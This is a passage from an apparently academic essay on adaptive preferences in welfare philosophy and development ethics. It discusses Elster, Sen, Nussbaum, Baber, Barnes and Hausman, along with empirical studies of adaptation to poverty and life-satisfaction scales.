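| Elster | Adaptive only if her wish for food faded without her noticing | Not adaptive if she never felt the lack of hearing | Not adaptive while he still wants a safer job |
| Sen | Her contentment does not show that she is well fed | Her contentment does not settle what she is able to do | His acceptance does not show that the job is acceptable |
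| Nussbaum | Discount her preference if she sees no value in being well fed | Discount it only if deafness deprives her of a central capability | Nothing to discount if he still values his health |
| Khader | Adaptive, but probably reasonable | Not adaptive if deaf people can flourish | Adaptive by the wording, though her warnings point to a lack of options |

Sen gives no definition, so his row shows what follows from his argument about satisfaction.

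### The woman who eats last

Elster would need to know what has gone on in this woman's mind. If she is hungry and gives up food so that her children can eat, she still wants the food and is overriding that desire. If she has slowly come to feel that a woman needs very little, without realising why, her preference is adaptive. She would be equally thin in both cases and might say the same things to a visitor.

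Khader's definition covers her either way. She is undernourished, she formed the preference amid scarcity, and she would presumably eat more if there were enough for everyone. But if her choice is reasonable, it is odd to say that her preference is the problem. Cudd asks why we should not simply call it a choice made under bad conditions.

*What are Adaptive Preferences?* tries to remove the oddity by giving the term two meanings. A preference is "well-being adaptive" if it is irrational and a poor guide to the person's own interests, and "justice adaptive" if it is a poor guide to what she is entitled to. The fox would be better off with the grapes but has no right to them, so his preference is only well-being adaptive. The mother may be doing the best she can for herself if she cares more about her children than about her own health, or expects them to look after her in old age. Her preference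 may then be only justice adaptive, because it gives a health service no reason to do less for her.

This distinction is useful because it lets us respect her judgement and still object to how little food she gets. The claim about her interests is less convincing. A mother can have excellent reasons to go hungry for her children and still be worse off for it, because she cares about more than her own welfare. If she expects her children to support her later, going hungry may benefit her in the long run, but only because she has no pension or other security.

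### The worker who takes the dangerous job

Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, argues that most well-known examples of adaptive preference are really sensible choices from bad options. On Baber's reading, Jayamma would most like a better job without frustration, then her present job without frustration, and last her present job with frustration. Since she has good reason to think she can't get a better job, she is wise not to spend her days angry about it.

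Vasanti preferred a home without beatings to a home with occasional beatings, and preferred either to being homeless. She believed her own family would not take her back. This was reasonable, given what usually happened to women who left, but she was wrong. When she learned that they would take her back, she left her husband.

Baber distinguishes desires, which are felt cravings that hurt when unsatisfied, from preferences, which are dispositions to choose one thing over another after due deliberation and with all the relevant information. Baber has stopped craving cheese by dieting, but would still choose it over vegetables if it weren't fattening. Likewise, the women of Andhra Pradesh may have stopped craving clean water while still preferring it. A preference-satisfaction theorist can then say that they were badly off because so much of what they preferred was unavailable to them. The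 theorist can also say that Vasanti was better off with her husband than on the street without implying that Vasanti was well off.

Baber contrasts the women in Nussbaum's examples with the hostages in a 1973 Stockholm bank robbery, who became attached to their captors. One hostage begged the prime minister to let her leave with the robbers. The women took better options once they believed those options were real, whereas the hostages were not eager to escape when they had the chance. Baber infers that the hostages' preferences had changed, but not the women's.

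Elster points out that adaptive preferences tend to reverse when the options do, which gives a reason to doubt this inference. We would expect the women to be eager once they had better options, whether they had always preferred those options or had only recently begun to want them again.

Baber's definition also makes the disagreement with Nussbaum smaller than it looks. If preferences are what people would choose with full information, someone who has never heard of Sanskrit can prefer studying it to studying Spanish. Likewise, the village women could have preferred clean water all along and still not have wanted it at the time, as Nussbaum says.

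They do disagree about what such women need. Baber considers consciousness-raising humiliating and wasteful, and recommends money and public goods such as roads, electricity and policing. Vasanti's story supports this view, because she needed a place to go rather than a change in her values. The Andhra Pradesh case supports it less well, since the women there began to protest after a programme of the kind Baber dislikes. Baber replies that what the programme gave them was information about what was possible, and nothing in Nussbaum's account rules this out.

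Baber's defence of utilitarianism should trouble anyone who relies on records of what people choose or say, because it succeeds by conceding that choices often fail to reveal preferences. People may be misinformed or have good reason to be pessimistic. Baber has similar doubts about surveys. In Rwanda, 96% of women told the World Values Survey that wife-beating can be justified, but Baber suspects that many women who answer such questions are reporting the local rules rather than their own values. In Nigeria, the share who said it was all right fell from 44% in 2003 to 21% in 2013. Baber thinks women may have learned that other communities have other rules, but their values may also have changed, and the figures fit both explanations.

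The quarry worker fits Baber's description better than any of these women, because he knows about the dust and would leave tomorrow for a safer job at the same pay. Whether his preference meets Khader's definition depends on how we describe it. It would be strange to say that he prefers breathing dust. He does prefer this job to seeing his family go hungry, and that preference meets all three of her conditions, but nothing about it needs correcting.

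### The disabled person who is content

In *Precis of The Minority Body*, a summary of her 2016 book, the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes defends the view that physical disability is a "mere difference", meaning that it may involve real harms but does not by itself make a person worse off overall. She argues that dismissing most disabled people's positive testimony about their lives as adaptive is unjustified. She considers it a case of testimonial injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for giving someone's word too little credit out of prejudice.

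Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with “You Say You're Happy, but ... ” Reasoning?*, examines Barnes's argument that Nussbaum's test begs the question, because we can call a deaf woman's contentment adaptive only if we have already decided that deafness is bad for her. Barnes adds that people could similarly explain away the contentment of gay people or of women. Most people in the 1950s thought it was common sense that being gay was worse than being straight, which is a reason to distrust similar intuitions about disability now.

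Marsh replies that sceptics need not apply their reasoning to gay people or women, since sceptics don't believe these lives are worse. That is a fair answer to the charge of overgeneralising, but not to the other charge. If sceptics call preferences "adaptive" only where they already think a life is worse, the label adds no evidence that it is worse.

Marsh's more effective point is that people can know some things about their own lives better than they know other things. The deaf woman is in an excellent position to say that she values her life as it is. She is less well placed to say that she would have been no happier with hearing, which she has never had, and even less well placed to say that disabled people in general are no worse off than others, particularly because their testimony varies. Ellen Painter Dollar, who writes about living with a disorder that makes bones break easily,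 says she hates her disability but not her life. Hearing people who are sure they would be miserable if deaf are also guessing about a life they haven't lived.

Even so, Marsh favours more trust in disabled people's reports of contentment. Everyone adapts, and most people are inclined to be optimistic, so anyone who discounts those reports on these grounds should discount her own as well. This seems right, since adaptation can't be a reason to disbelieve only the people whose lives we already pity.

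Nussbaum's list may not imply that the deaf woman is deprived. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* argues that being able to use one's senses need not mean using all five, and that deaf people often lack education or work because hearing people have arranged society to suit themselves. The paper treats chronic pain and severe paralysis differently, because changes in society would not restore what they take away. It would disregard a preference for living with such a condition when drawing up the list, without calling the person who has it irrational.

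Barnes's defence doesn't extend to the woman who eats last. In *Replies to Commentaries*, Barnes (2020) confines her account to physical disability and says that a mere-difference view of health inequalities would be a disaster. According to *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, she is also willing to distrust preferences that arise from social wrongs, such as those of an abused spouse. The woman who eats last goes hungry because of custom, so her case is closer to the abused spouse's than to the deaf woman's.

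### Whether adaptation is the problem

In all three cases, the verdict has depended mostly on whether the person is deprived. Dorsey (2018) generalises the point in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*. Dorsey takes no position on whether the preferences in the usual examples are objectionable, but argues that if they are, it cannot be because they are adaptive.

Suppose two women eat too little to stay healthy. One has adapted to scarcity, and the other grew up with plenty and copied the habit from an aunt she admired. If both are worse off for it, the explanation is that they eat too little, not adaptation, since only one of them has adapted. Conversely, the pianist who comes to love teaching may have adapted without being worse off.

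Nussbaum can accept all of this, since she objects to what people have come to prefer, not to the fact that they adapted. Khader can accept most of it. It conflicts more with Elster's view, because he thinks the origin of a want matters in itself. His main complaint is about autonomy, though, and Dorsey's argument is harder to reject when it is about welfare.

Some philosophers still think adaptation matters. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* replies to Dorsey that the fault is a kind of irrationality. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person from one point in time and good for her from another, because some experiences transform people. A woman about to enter a strict religious community might dread becoming someone who is content there, and ten years later be glad she became that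 person. If Terlazzo is right, we can't say whether adapting was good for her without choosing a point in her life from which to judge.

Adaptation also affects what we can learn from people, which is a better reason to care about it. If the woman who eats last would have come to feel that she had enough on almost any amount of food, we learn very little about whether she has enough from her saying so. Dorsey could agree, because adaptation can be a problem for our evidence without being the reason her life goes badly.

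### Poor options and changed preferences

Two quarry workers can make the same choice for different reasons. Suppose both once preferred a safe job at the same pay to the quarry job, but one of them no longer does. The table shows how each worker now ranks the quarry job, no work at all, and the safe job, which nobody is offering.

| | Worker with poor options | Worker with a changed preference |
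|---|---|---|
| Ranks highest | Safe job | Quarry job |
| Ranks second | Quarry job | Safe job |
| Ranks lowest | No work | No work |
| Chooses, if there is no safe job | Quarry job | Quarry job |

As long as nobody offers the two men a safe job, we cannot tell them apart by their choices. Both might also say they are satisfied, one because he sees no use in complaining and the other because he has come to like the work.

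On the simple preference-satisfaction theory, the man with poor options would be better off in a safe job, and we go wrong only if we infer from his choice that he likes the quarry best. The same theory gives us no reason to think that the man whose preference has changed would gain anything by leaving. To say that he would, we need a different theory of welfare, as with the tenant in her damp flat. He might also turn down a safe job, which would be enough for the man with poor options.

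Offering the safe job could give a misleading answer about which man is which. A man who wants to leave may refuse because he doesn't trust the offer. Baber notes that people whose lives have always been hard are often slow to believe in improvements, and with good reason. A man whose preference has adapted may accept because his old wish revives once it has some chance of coming true. It would help to know what each man was willing to do before the offer. Someone who spends his free days asking about work elsewhere, or who would take a pay cut to get away from the dust, probably still wants to leave.

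Poor options can also change people's preferences. A man may take a quarry job only because he has to, and after ten years without an alternative he may no longer want any other job, even though his behavior has stayed the same.

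## Whether deprived people do adapt

Hardship may have changed what the man with ten years in the quarry wants, but how often this happens to people is an empirical question. David Clark (2009) observes in *Adaptation, Poverty and Well-Being* that many writers on development ethics accept that poor people suppress their wants, hopes and aspirations, and often give this as a main reason for preferring Sen's capability approach to measures of satisfaction. The evidence is thinner than the idea's popularity suggests, partly because researchers have measured several different things and called them all adaptation.

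### Scales, aspirations and rankings

Hardship can change a person's aspirations (what she hopes for or thinks she needs), the scale on which she reports her satisfaction, or the way she ranks her options. Only the last is a change of preference in Elster's sense.

Suppose the tenant in the damp flat gives three homes marks out of ten when she moves in, and again five years later.

| | On moving in | Later, if only her scale has shifted | Later, if her ranking has changed |
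|---|---|---|---|
| Dry flat | 7 | 10 | 5 |
| Damp flat, where she lives | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Hostel | 1 | 4 | 1 |

If her scale has shifted but her ranking of homes has not, she now rates every home three points higher because she judges homes by what someone like her can expect. She would still move to the dry flat if offered it. If her ranking has changed, she would turn the flat down. An interviewer who asks only about her present home will record a rise from 3 to 6 in both cases.

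Her aspirations can fall while her ranking of flats stays the same. She may stop reading advertisements for dry flats and say that a roof and a lock are all anyone needs, yet still think a dry flat would be better. Her satisfaction score may also rise because she feels better, perhaps after making friends in the building. A hedonist would count that as a real gain in welfare, but we can't tell it apart from the other changes using a single satisfaction score.

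### The widows of Singur

Sen's example of the widows who hardly ever complained about their health comes from a survey in Singur, Bengal, which Lal and Seal (1949) published as *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. Sen compares widows with widowers at one time. Without the widows' answers from an earlier, better period, we can't tell whether their view of their health had changed.

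In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, Sen (1987) gives several reasons why deprived people may not complain. They may be used to inequality, unaware that society could change, without hope, or convinced that the established order is legitimate. Limiting their desires to what seems feasible then saves them from disappointment. These reasons involve different kinds of adaptation, and some involve none. For example, a woman who has never heard of anything better hasn't given up a wish for it, because she never had one.

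There are also explanations that don't involve adaptation. Sen reports a common observation that a typical rural Indian woman, asked about her personal welfare, would find the question unintelligible or answer it for her whole family. Some scholars conclude that the idea of personal welfare doesn't apply in such societies. Sen disagrees, because being undernourished is bad for a woman whether or not she thinks in terms of personal welfare. But an interviewer who asks about her welfare may still get an answer about her family's. Nussbaum also points out that women often speak differently in the presence of oppression than they do to people they trust, and she cites evidence of everyday resistance among women in South Asia.

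Sen relies on signs of deprivation that don't depend on what people say about their own lives. For example, the number of women for every 1,000 men in India fell from 972 in 1901 to 935 in 1981, which he connects with women's poorer treatment. Such figures support his claim that women can be badly off without saying so. But to find out whether people adapt, researchers have to follow the same people over time.

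### People who become poor

Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2014), in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, did this with a German survey that interviews the same households every year. They had about 438,000 answers from almost 54,000 people, covering 1985 to 2012. Respondents rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. They counted people as poor if their household income, adjusted for household size, was below 60% of the national median.

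The study compared each person's scores across different years, so that habitually cheerful or gloomy people would not distort the result. People just below the poverty line scored 0.138 points lower than when they were not poor, a difference about as large as the boost from marriage. For people whose income was half the poverty line, the drop was 0.138 + 0.5 × 0.429, or about 0.35 points, roughly the same as after a separation.

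To test for adaptation, the team used 8,115 spells of poverty that it could follow from the beginning. It estimated the loss separately by how long people had been poor, from less than a year to five years or more. The loss should have shrunk with time if people adapted, but it stayed at around 0.2 to 0.3 points. The one clear exception was a smaller loss among women who had been poor for at least five years. Women who were 60 or older when they became poor accounted for this exception, and the team suspects a link with widowhood. Fewer than 300 of about 4,600 spells among women lasted at least five years.

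The team also checked whether other factors were hiding adaptation. Falling incomes could hide a recovery, but accounting for how poor people were made no difference. Resilient people might escape poverty early, leaving less resilient people in the longer spells, but the pattern was the same when the team dropped the shorter spells. Unemployment, to which earlier studies had found little adaptation, did not explain the result either. Fewer than a tenth of the spells began with a job loss, and the people in those spells recovered more than the rest.

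These findings are hard to reconcile with earlier work by Di Tella and colleagues, who used the same German survey and found that people adapted completely to changes in income within four years. Clark and colleagues reply that those changes included rises as well as falls, and that few took people into poverty. Poverty can't be the whole explanation, because Clark and colleagues also found no adaptation to falls in income generally, although falling into poverty was about twice as bad as other falls. People may get used to having more money but not to having less.

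The test leaves out the people Sen was most worried about. The team could measure how long someone had been poor only if it saw her become poor, so it excluded people who were already poor when they joined the survey, unless they later escaped poverty and became poor again. The people who entered poverty during the survey lost over 40% of their real income on average, and they could remember their lives before. A woman who has been undernourished since childhood has no such memory, and we can't learn from the German data how she would rate her life.

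### Changes in how people use the scale

Scores could also stay level because two changes cancel out. Suppose a poor family's life slowly gets worse as its savings run out, while its members come to give a six to a life they would once have rated lower. Their scores could stay at six throughout. Clark and colleagues argue that changes in how people use the scale don't matter if scores don't recover, but that holds only if nothing else is lowering the scores.

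Kaiser (2020), in *Using memories to assess the intrapersonal comparability of wellbeing reports*, used people's memories to look for such shifts in a long-running British survey. If a woman rates her life a five both this year and last year, but says she is less satisfied than she was then, she has probably changed what she means by five. Kaiser found that circumstances that affect people's satisfaction typically affect their use of the scale in the same direction. Unemployment and bereavement appeared to have particularly strong effects on scale use. If people who lose their jobs start to call a worse life a five, their scores will understate how much they have lost.

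The method relies on people remembering accurately. Prati examined the same British survey, in which over 27,000 people said each year for 12 years whether they were more, less or equally satisfied compared with the year before. Their answers often contradicted the scores they had given at the time. Features of the scale could not explain all the contradictions, and Prati found signs of biased recall. So when someone's memory contradicts their scores, they may have changed how they use the scale or misremembered the previous year.

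Another approach is to ask people how they choose their satisfaction scores, as Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) did in long interviews. *Evidence against the simple validity of life satisfaction scales*, which reports the interviews, casts doubt on taking the scores at face value. Researchers who analyse these scores usually assume that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 7 to 8, that one person's 7 means the same as another's, and that a person's 7 means the same from year to year. Scale adaptation violates the last assumption. Clark and colleagues compare each person with herself, which accounts for lasting differences between people but not for changes in how a person uses the scale.

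### Very poor families in better houses

An experiment in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay did include people in severe poverty. TECHO, a Latin American charity, provided prefabricated houses to families in slums, many of whom lived in shacks of cardboard, tin and plastic with dirt floors. The new houses measured six metres by three and had insulated pinewood or aluminium walls, a tin roof, and a floor raised to keep out the damp. They had no kitchen, bathroom or running water. Each house cost less than $1,000, of which the family paid a tenth.

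In *Do material improvements make people permanently happier?*, the economist Sebastian Galiani describes the results of the study he ran with Paul Gertler and Raimundo Undurraga. The houses were allocated at random, much as in a lottery, so differences between families with and without one can be attributed to the house. After 16 months, families with new houses were substantially more satisfied than those without. Eight months later, about 60% of that gain had disappeared. The pattern was similar for satisfaction with quality of life and with the house itself.

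The fading is less certain than the initial gain, because the team had less experimental control over how long families had lived in their houses. It is still evidence against an earlier hypothesis, from the psychologists Shane Frederick and George Loewenstein, that people don't adapt when it comes to basic necessities.

Satisfaction may have faded because the pleasure of a dry floor wore off, because the families began to want a bathroom, or because they raised their standard for calling a house satisfactory. None of these explanations would mean that they now liked the shack as much as the house. Yet an official who judged the programme only by satisfaction would credit it with less than half as much benefit after two years as at 16 months, even though the houses were much the same.

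The experiment concerns people getting used to an improvement, whereas Sen's worry is about people getting used to deprivation. The initial gain in satisfaction is more informative about Sen's worry than its later fading. These families had been living in some of the worst housing in their countries, and a modest house made them much more satisfied, so they had not adapted completely to their shacks, if they had adapted at all.

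### What poor people think they need

Aspirations are easier to study than rankings, because researchers can ask people how much they think is enough. In *A Multidimensional Analysis of Adaptation in a Developing Country Context*, Barr and Clark (2007) note that in European surveys, people with higher incomes also aspire to higher incomes. They wanted to know whether the same is true of much poorer people and of things other than money.

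Their later article, *Do the Poor Adapt to Low Income, Minimal Education and Ill-health?* (2010), reports what poor South Africans believed a person needs to get by and to live well. People with higher household incomes gave higher figures for the income needed, as did people whose neighbours and others close to them had higher incomes. People with more education thought more education was necessary. The pattern was reversed for health, as people thought more health was necessary to get by when more of those around them were ill or disabled.

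The results for income and education are what we would expect if people lower their aspirations to fit their circumstances, but there could be other explanations. Someone who believes education is essential will probably stay at school longer, so the belief may come before the schooling. Living among richer people may also make it more expensive to get by, for example through higher rents. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to track people's beliefs before and after their circumstances changed.

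Adaptation does not easily explain the result for health. Perhaps people who see illness every day know better how much harm it does. Deprivation can even leave people wanting more than others do. Nussbaum recounts an example that the philosopher Richard Brandt took from a newspaper advice column, about a man who grew up poor and fatherless in the Depression. Though he later became wealthy, he was so anxious to save for his old age that he bought second-hand clothes and ate stale bread.

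Even when people's aspirations fall, their preferences may stay the same. A woman who says that four years of school are enough to get by is describing a minimum. She might still choose ten years for herself or her daughter if she could.

### Whether rankings change

None of these studies measured how people rank their options. A direct test would ask the same people to rank the same homes or jobs before and after their circumstances changed, including ones they could not have. Making some of the choices real would be better still. Researchers could ask the families in the TECHO houses, for instance, how much they would have to be paid to move back to a shack. If a family's satisfaction had fallen back but the sum had not, its ranking would probably be unchanged.

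The indirect evidence suggests that deprived people often go on preferring something better. The families in the slums paid towards their new houses, so they presumably preferred a house to keeping both their shack and the money. Nussbaum's villagers in Andhra Pradesh did not want to go back to their old way of life. But we don't know how either group ranked these options before the better one appeared, so their wish for it may have faded and then returned.

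Scale adaptation therefore has the most direct support, though Prati's findings leave its size uncertain. People with less income and education do seem to aspire to less of them, but it is unclear how much of this is adaptation. There is little evidence that deprivation commonly reverses people's rankings, and the studies are least informative about people who have been deprived all their lives. If those people say their lives are going badly despite pressure to expect little, they have probably not adapted. High satisfaction is harder to interpret, because they may have changed only what they mean by a life going "well".

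## When a preference is evidence of welfare

In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) conclude that welfare does not consist in getting what one prefers. People often want things for reasons other than their own interests, and someone with false beliefs may prefer what is worse for her. Both are problems for cost-benefit analysis, in which economists add up what people would pay for the effects of a policy and treat the total as a measure of welfare. They are also problems for using deprived people's choices as evidence of their welfare in place of their reported satisfaction, which may only reflect lowered standards.

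They still defend cost-benefit analysis, because they think it only requires preferences to be evidence of welfare. On this evidential view, people's preferences are reliable signs of what is good for them when they are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them. A doctor similarly treats a fever as evidence of an infection without thinking that the infection consists in the fever. Hausman (2012), in *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, accepts that there is little reason to satisfy preferences where they are poor evidence of welfare.

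### Three conditions

In *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, Hersch sets out the conditions that a choice must meet, according to Hausman's later work, before we may treat it as evidence of welfare.

1. The person has true beliefs about which options are feasible.
2. She is a competent judge of what is good for her.
3. She is choosing with the aim of promoting her own welfare.

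Someone who drinks from a glass without knowing it contains arsenic fails the first condition. A smoker who knows she should quit for her own sake but lights up out of weakness fails the third, as does a hungry person who gives her sandwich to a starving stranger.

The three conditions give sensible results in the earlier cases. Vasanti stayed with a violent husband because she wrongly believed that her family would not take her back, so she fails the first condition. The woman who eats last for her children's sake fails the third. The quarry worker with poor options meets all three. His choice is good evidence that the quarry is better for him than no work, but not that he is doing well, because a person can correctly prefer the better of two bad options.

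### Whether adaptation breaks them

Suppose the tenant in the damp flat no longer wants a dry one. She may know exactly which flats she can afford, and that knowledge may have made her stop wanting anything better. She is also choosing for herself. An adapted preference can therefore meet both the first and third conditions, so we have to ask whether she is a competent judge.

Hersch thinks that people like the tenant misjudge their own good. Sen described a destitute beggar, a landless labourer and a subjugated housewife who might all judge that their lives are going well, and Hersch says we can tell from platitudes that they are mistaken. These platitudes are claims that nearly everyone accepts, such as that enjoyment makes a life better and illness makes it worse. Hausman relies on them to apply his conditions for when a preference is evidence of welfare without needing a theory of welfare.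 Since the damp is making the tenant ill, we could say that she is mistaken too.

If we call a nurse incompetent because she is content with a damp flat that makes her cough, we have learned how she is doing from her cough, and her preference has added nothing. If we call people incompetent whenever they are content with something bad for them, the competence condition amounts to saying that preferences are good evidence except when they are wrong. To be useful, competence has to be something we can check without already knowing what is good for the person. We could ask whether she has ever lived in a dry flat, or whether she knows what damp does to the lungs. But a nurse who grew up in a dry house would pass both tests and might still have stopped minding the damp.

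Hersch suggests a more charitable use of platitudes, which is to find the kinds of situation in which people judge well and then trust people in similar situations where no platitude applies. For example, no platitude settles whether school uniforms should be cotton or polyester, but we have no special reason to doubt the preferences of those who wear them. On this reading, we could trust the tenant to choose between two damp flats, since she knows both and has had no reason to talk herself out of either. We should be more careful when she compares her flat with a dry one, because adaptation would distort that comparison.

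### How much a report is worth

Evidence for a claim is something we would be less likely to see if the claim were false. If the tenant would call her flat "good" whatever it was like, her saying so is no evidence that it is good for her, however honest and well informed she is. We can measure the strength of her report with a likelihood ratio:

P(says "good" | well off) / P(says "good" | badly off)

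The likelihood ratio is the probability that a person who is well off says "good", divided by the probability that a person who is badly off says it. When someone says "good", we multiply our prior odds that she is well off by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

The numbers below are invented for illustration. Two buildings each have 100 well-housed tenants and 100 badly housed ones, so before we ask anyone, the chance that a given tenant is well housed is one half.

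| | Building with little adaptation | Building with much adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Well-housed tenants who say "good" | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Badly housed tenants who say "good" | 30 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.9/0.3 = 3 | 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 |
| Chance that a tenant who says "good" is well housed | 90/120 = 75% | 90/170 = 53% |
| Chance that a tenant who does not say "good" is badly housed | 70/80 = 88% | 20/30 = 67% |

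In the first building, a tenant's answer of "good" raises the chance that they are well housed from 50% to 75%. In the second, it raises the chance only to 53%. That answer is still evidence in favour of the flat, but it is so weak that an official would learn more by measuring the damp. Complaints are stronger evidence, because even in the second building two thirds of the tenants who do not say "good" are badly housed.

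A tenant's rating of "good" would be evidence of bad housing only if badly housed tenants gave it more often than well-housed ones. Adaptation alone doesn't usually cause this, since it would have to make people in damp flats more content with their housing than people in dry ones. But it can happen when we compare groups that answer by different standards, as may have happened with the widows and widowers of Singur.

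The ratio is the same whether the badly housed tenants have changed their preferences or only their scales. Either change makes "good" weaker evidence about their housing.

Collecting more answers helps less when the answers are not independent. Suppose ten neighbours in identical flats in the second building all say "good". If their answers were independent, the combined ratio would be 1.125 to the tenth power, or about 3.2, which is roughly the ratio for one answer in the first building. But neighbours who have got used to the same damp, and who hear each other make light of it, do not give independent answers, so a thousand of them might add little to the first ten.

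### Telling who is well off

To fill in the table, somebody has to sort the tenants into well housed and badly housed without using their answers. The evidential view is most open to attack at this step. In *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Sarch (2015) argues that the view's defenders have yet to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or at least that they are the best evidence we have. The defenders have to show that the ratio is well above 1, which they can't do without some other way to tell who is well off.

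Theories of welfare differ on how well the tenant with the cough is doing, so they would sort the tenants differently. If she has really stopped minding the damp, she may suffer less, and a hedonist could regard her answer of "good" as partly correct. How far adaptation weakens her report therefore depends on what the report is supposed to be evidence of.

The view that preferences are evidence of welfare can still hold where theories of welfare agree. Serious illness, for example, usually hurts, frustrates people's plans and appears on most lists of what is bad for us, so we could check people's reports about their health against medical examinations. We would then know how far to trust similar reports from people who haven't been examined. This doesn't help in cases where the theories disagree.

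Hersch argues that if platitudes can support relying on people's choices to measure welfare, they can also support relying on life-satisfaction surveys or moment-to-moment reports of pleasure and pain. It usually makes no difference which measure we use, but when they disagree, the evidential view gives us no reason to favour choices.

Hersch takes one example from a study of colonoscopies by Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman. Patients' preferences had almost no correlation with how long the procedure lasted (0.03), but a much stronger one (0.67) with an average of the worst pain and the pain in the last three minutes. A patient may therefore prefer a longer procedure, with more pain in total, if the pain tapers off at the end. Someone who goes by preferences may then recommend the longer procedure, even though adding up the pain moment by moment favors the shorter one.

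Hausman could reply that these patients are not competent judges because they have forgotten how much pain they felt, but this reply assumes that the pain still counts for as much as it did when they felt it, even if they now remember it as mild. A patient who disagrees is not obviously mistaken, and only a theory of welfare could show that she is.

The same conflict can affect national policy. Richard Easterlin found that richer people within a country tend to be happier, but that the link between income and happiness is much weaker across countries and over time. Other economists dispute the finding. If Easterlin is right, a government that measures welfare by income will put more weight on growth than one that measures it by reported happiness. Hersch concludes that policymakers have to adopt a theory of welfare, choose a measure for practical reasons, or give up trying to promote welfare.

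That is too pessimistic about cases in which the measures agree, as Hersch partly concedes. But adaptation typically makes them disagree. The tenant's choices and her answers on the form suggest that the flat is good for her, while the condition of her lungs suggests that it isn't. The evidential view is therefore least helpful in cases like hers, where we most need to know whether to believe what she reports.

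### Informed preferences as welfare itself

If we need a theory of welfare anyway, we could choose one that treats preferences as more than evidence. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) argues that a person's welfare consists in the satisfaction of her informed preferences. These preferences must be reasonably consistent, so that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. They must also be based on accurate information and careful judgement, but they need not be based on complete information or unlimited powers of reasoning, because a person who had those might be so unlike us that her preferences would have no bearing on what is good for us.

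Hausman and McPherson object that preferring one thing to another does not make it better for the person, whatever conditions we place on the preference. Fumagalli answers that every theory of welfare has disputed cases, and that people with informed and consistent preferences tend to do better by satisfying them than people with confused ones. But we would also expect the second point to hold if informed preferences were merely good evidence of welfare, so it doesn't favour Fumagalli's theory over that view.

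Fumagalli is more persuasive when he criticises the evidential view. Hausman himself acknowledges that people often fail to meet all of the view's conditions at once. Platitudes such as "health and enjoyment are good for us" also can't settle the many cases where theories of welfare disagree.

To apply Fumagalli's theory, we have to find out people's informed preferences. One method comes from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. They count one option as clearly better than another only if the person never chooses the second when she could have the first. If her choice changes with something that should not matter to her welfare, such as the order of a menu, they leave the comparison open unless they can show that one of the choices was a mistake. Researchers can look for mistakes by asking people factual questions about the options, or by tracking their eyes to see whether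 they looked at every option.

These methods work well for confusion but less well for adaptation. The tenant may never have had the chance to accept or refuse a dry flat. If she would have accepted one when she moved in but would refuse it now, we have to decide whether her years in the damp are an irrelevant influence, like the order of a menu, or whether they taught her something about what suits her. She may have been well informed and consistent both times, so checking for those doesn't settle the question.

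Fumagalli mentions that people can adapt to what harms them and come to prefer it, but treats this as a problem for theories that count every actual preference. It is also a problem for theories that count only informed preferences, if people keep the adapted preference once they are informed. In that case, Fumagalli has to say that the tenant who has adapted to bad housing is well housed, or add a further condition. A defender of the evidential view can at least say that her preference is misleading evidence of her welfare.

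### Preferences biased towards the present

The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, who supplied Elster's bread and wine example, thinks we can compare situations even if people's preferences change with them. In *Democracy, the Market, and Human Behaviour* (2012), he likens changing preferences to a measuring rod whose length depends on the table it is measuring. Such a rod could still be useful if we knew how its length changed.

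He uses "adaptive" in a different sense from Elster. For him, preferences are adaptive if people value their present situation more highly, compared with the alternatives, than they would if they were living in one of those alternatives. For example, if a teacher gives coffee mugs to half of a class, the new owners will typically ask much more for a mug than the other students would pay. Their preferences are adaptive in this sense, although none of them is deprived or has given up on anything.

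Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, defines preferences as adaptive if anyone who prefers y to x while used to x still prefers y to x once used to y. For example, someone with adaptive preferences who lives in Berlin but would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after moving there. Elster's man who always wants to live in whichever city he is not living in violates this condition, while a person whose preferences never change satisfies it trivially.

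Such people may prefer A when they are used to A and B when they are used to B, so it may seem that we can only tell them to stay where they are. Von Weizsäcker's solution is to ask whether a person could get from one to the other in steps, each of which she would welcome at the time. The made-up rankings below show how this could work for the tenant.

| Once she is used to | Ranks highest | Ranks second | Ranks lowest |
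|---|---|---|---|
| Damp flat | Drier flat nearby | Damp flat | Dry flat across town |
| Drier flat nearby | Dry flat across town | Drier flat nearby | Damp flat |
| Dry flat across town | Dry flat across town | Drier flat nearby | Damp flat |

A woman living in a damp flat would refuse to move straight to a dry one across town. But she would gladly move to a drier flat nearby, and after living there she would gladly move to the dry one. No series of moves that she would welcome leads back to the damp flat. So the dry flat is, in an extended sense, better by her own preferences, even though she would turn it down today.

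The method would fail if a series of welcome steps could return a person to where he started. Von Weizsäcker imagines a man who values things less when he owns them. He sells his piano for €500, misses it, buys it back for €700, and then receives a gift of €200. He welcomes each of these steps and ends up with the same piano and the same amount of money as before.

If preferences are adaptive, there is a simple argument for why this cannot happen, provided we can put numbers on satisfaction and people get the most out of any situation once they are used to it. Write U(y | x) for the satisfaction that y gives someone who is used to x. If she moves from x to y because she prefers it, then

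U(y | y) ≥ U(y | x) > U(x | x).

Moving to y makes her more satisfied, and getting used to y does not undo the gain. After any number of such moves she is more satisfied than she was at the start, so she can't be back in the same place with the same habits.

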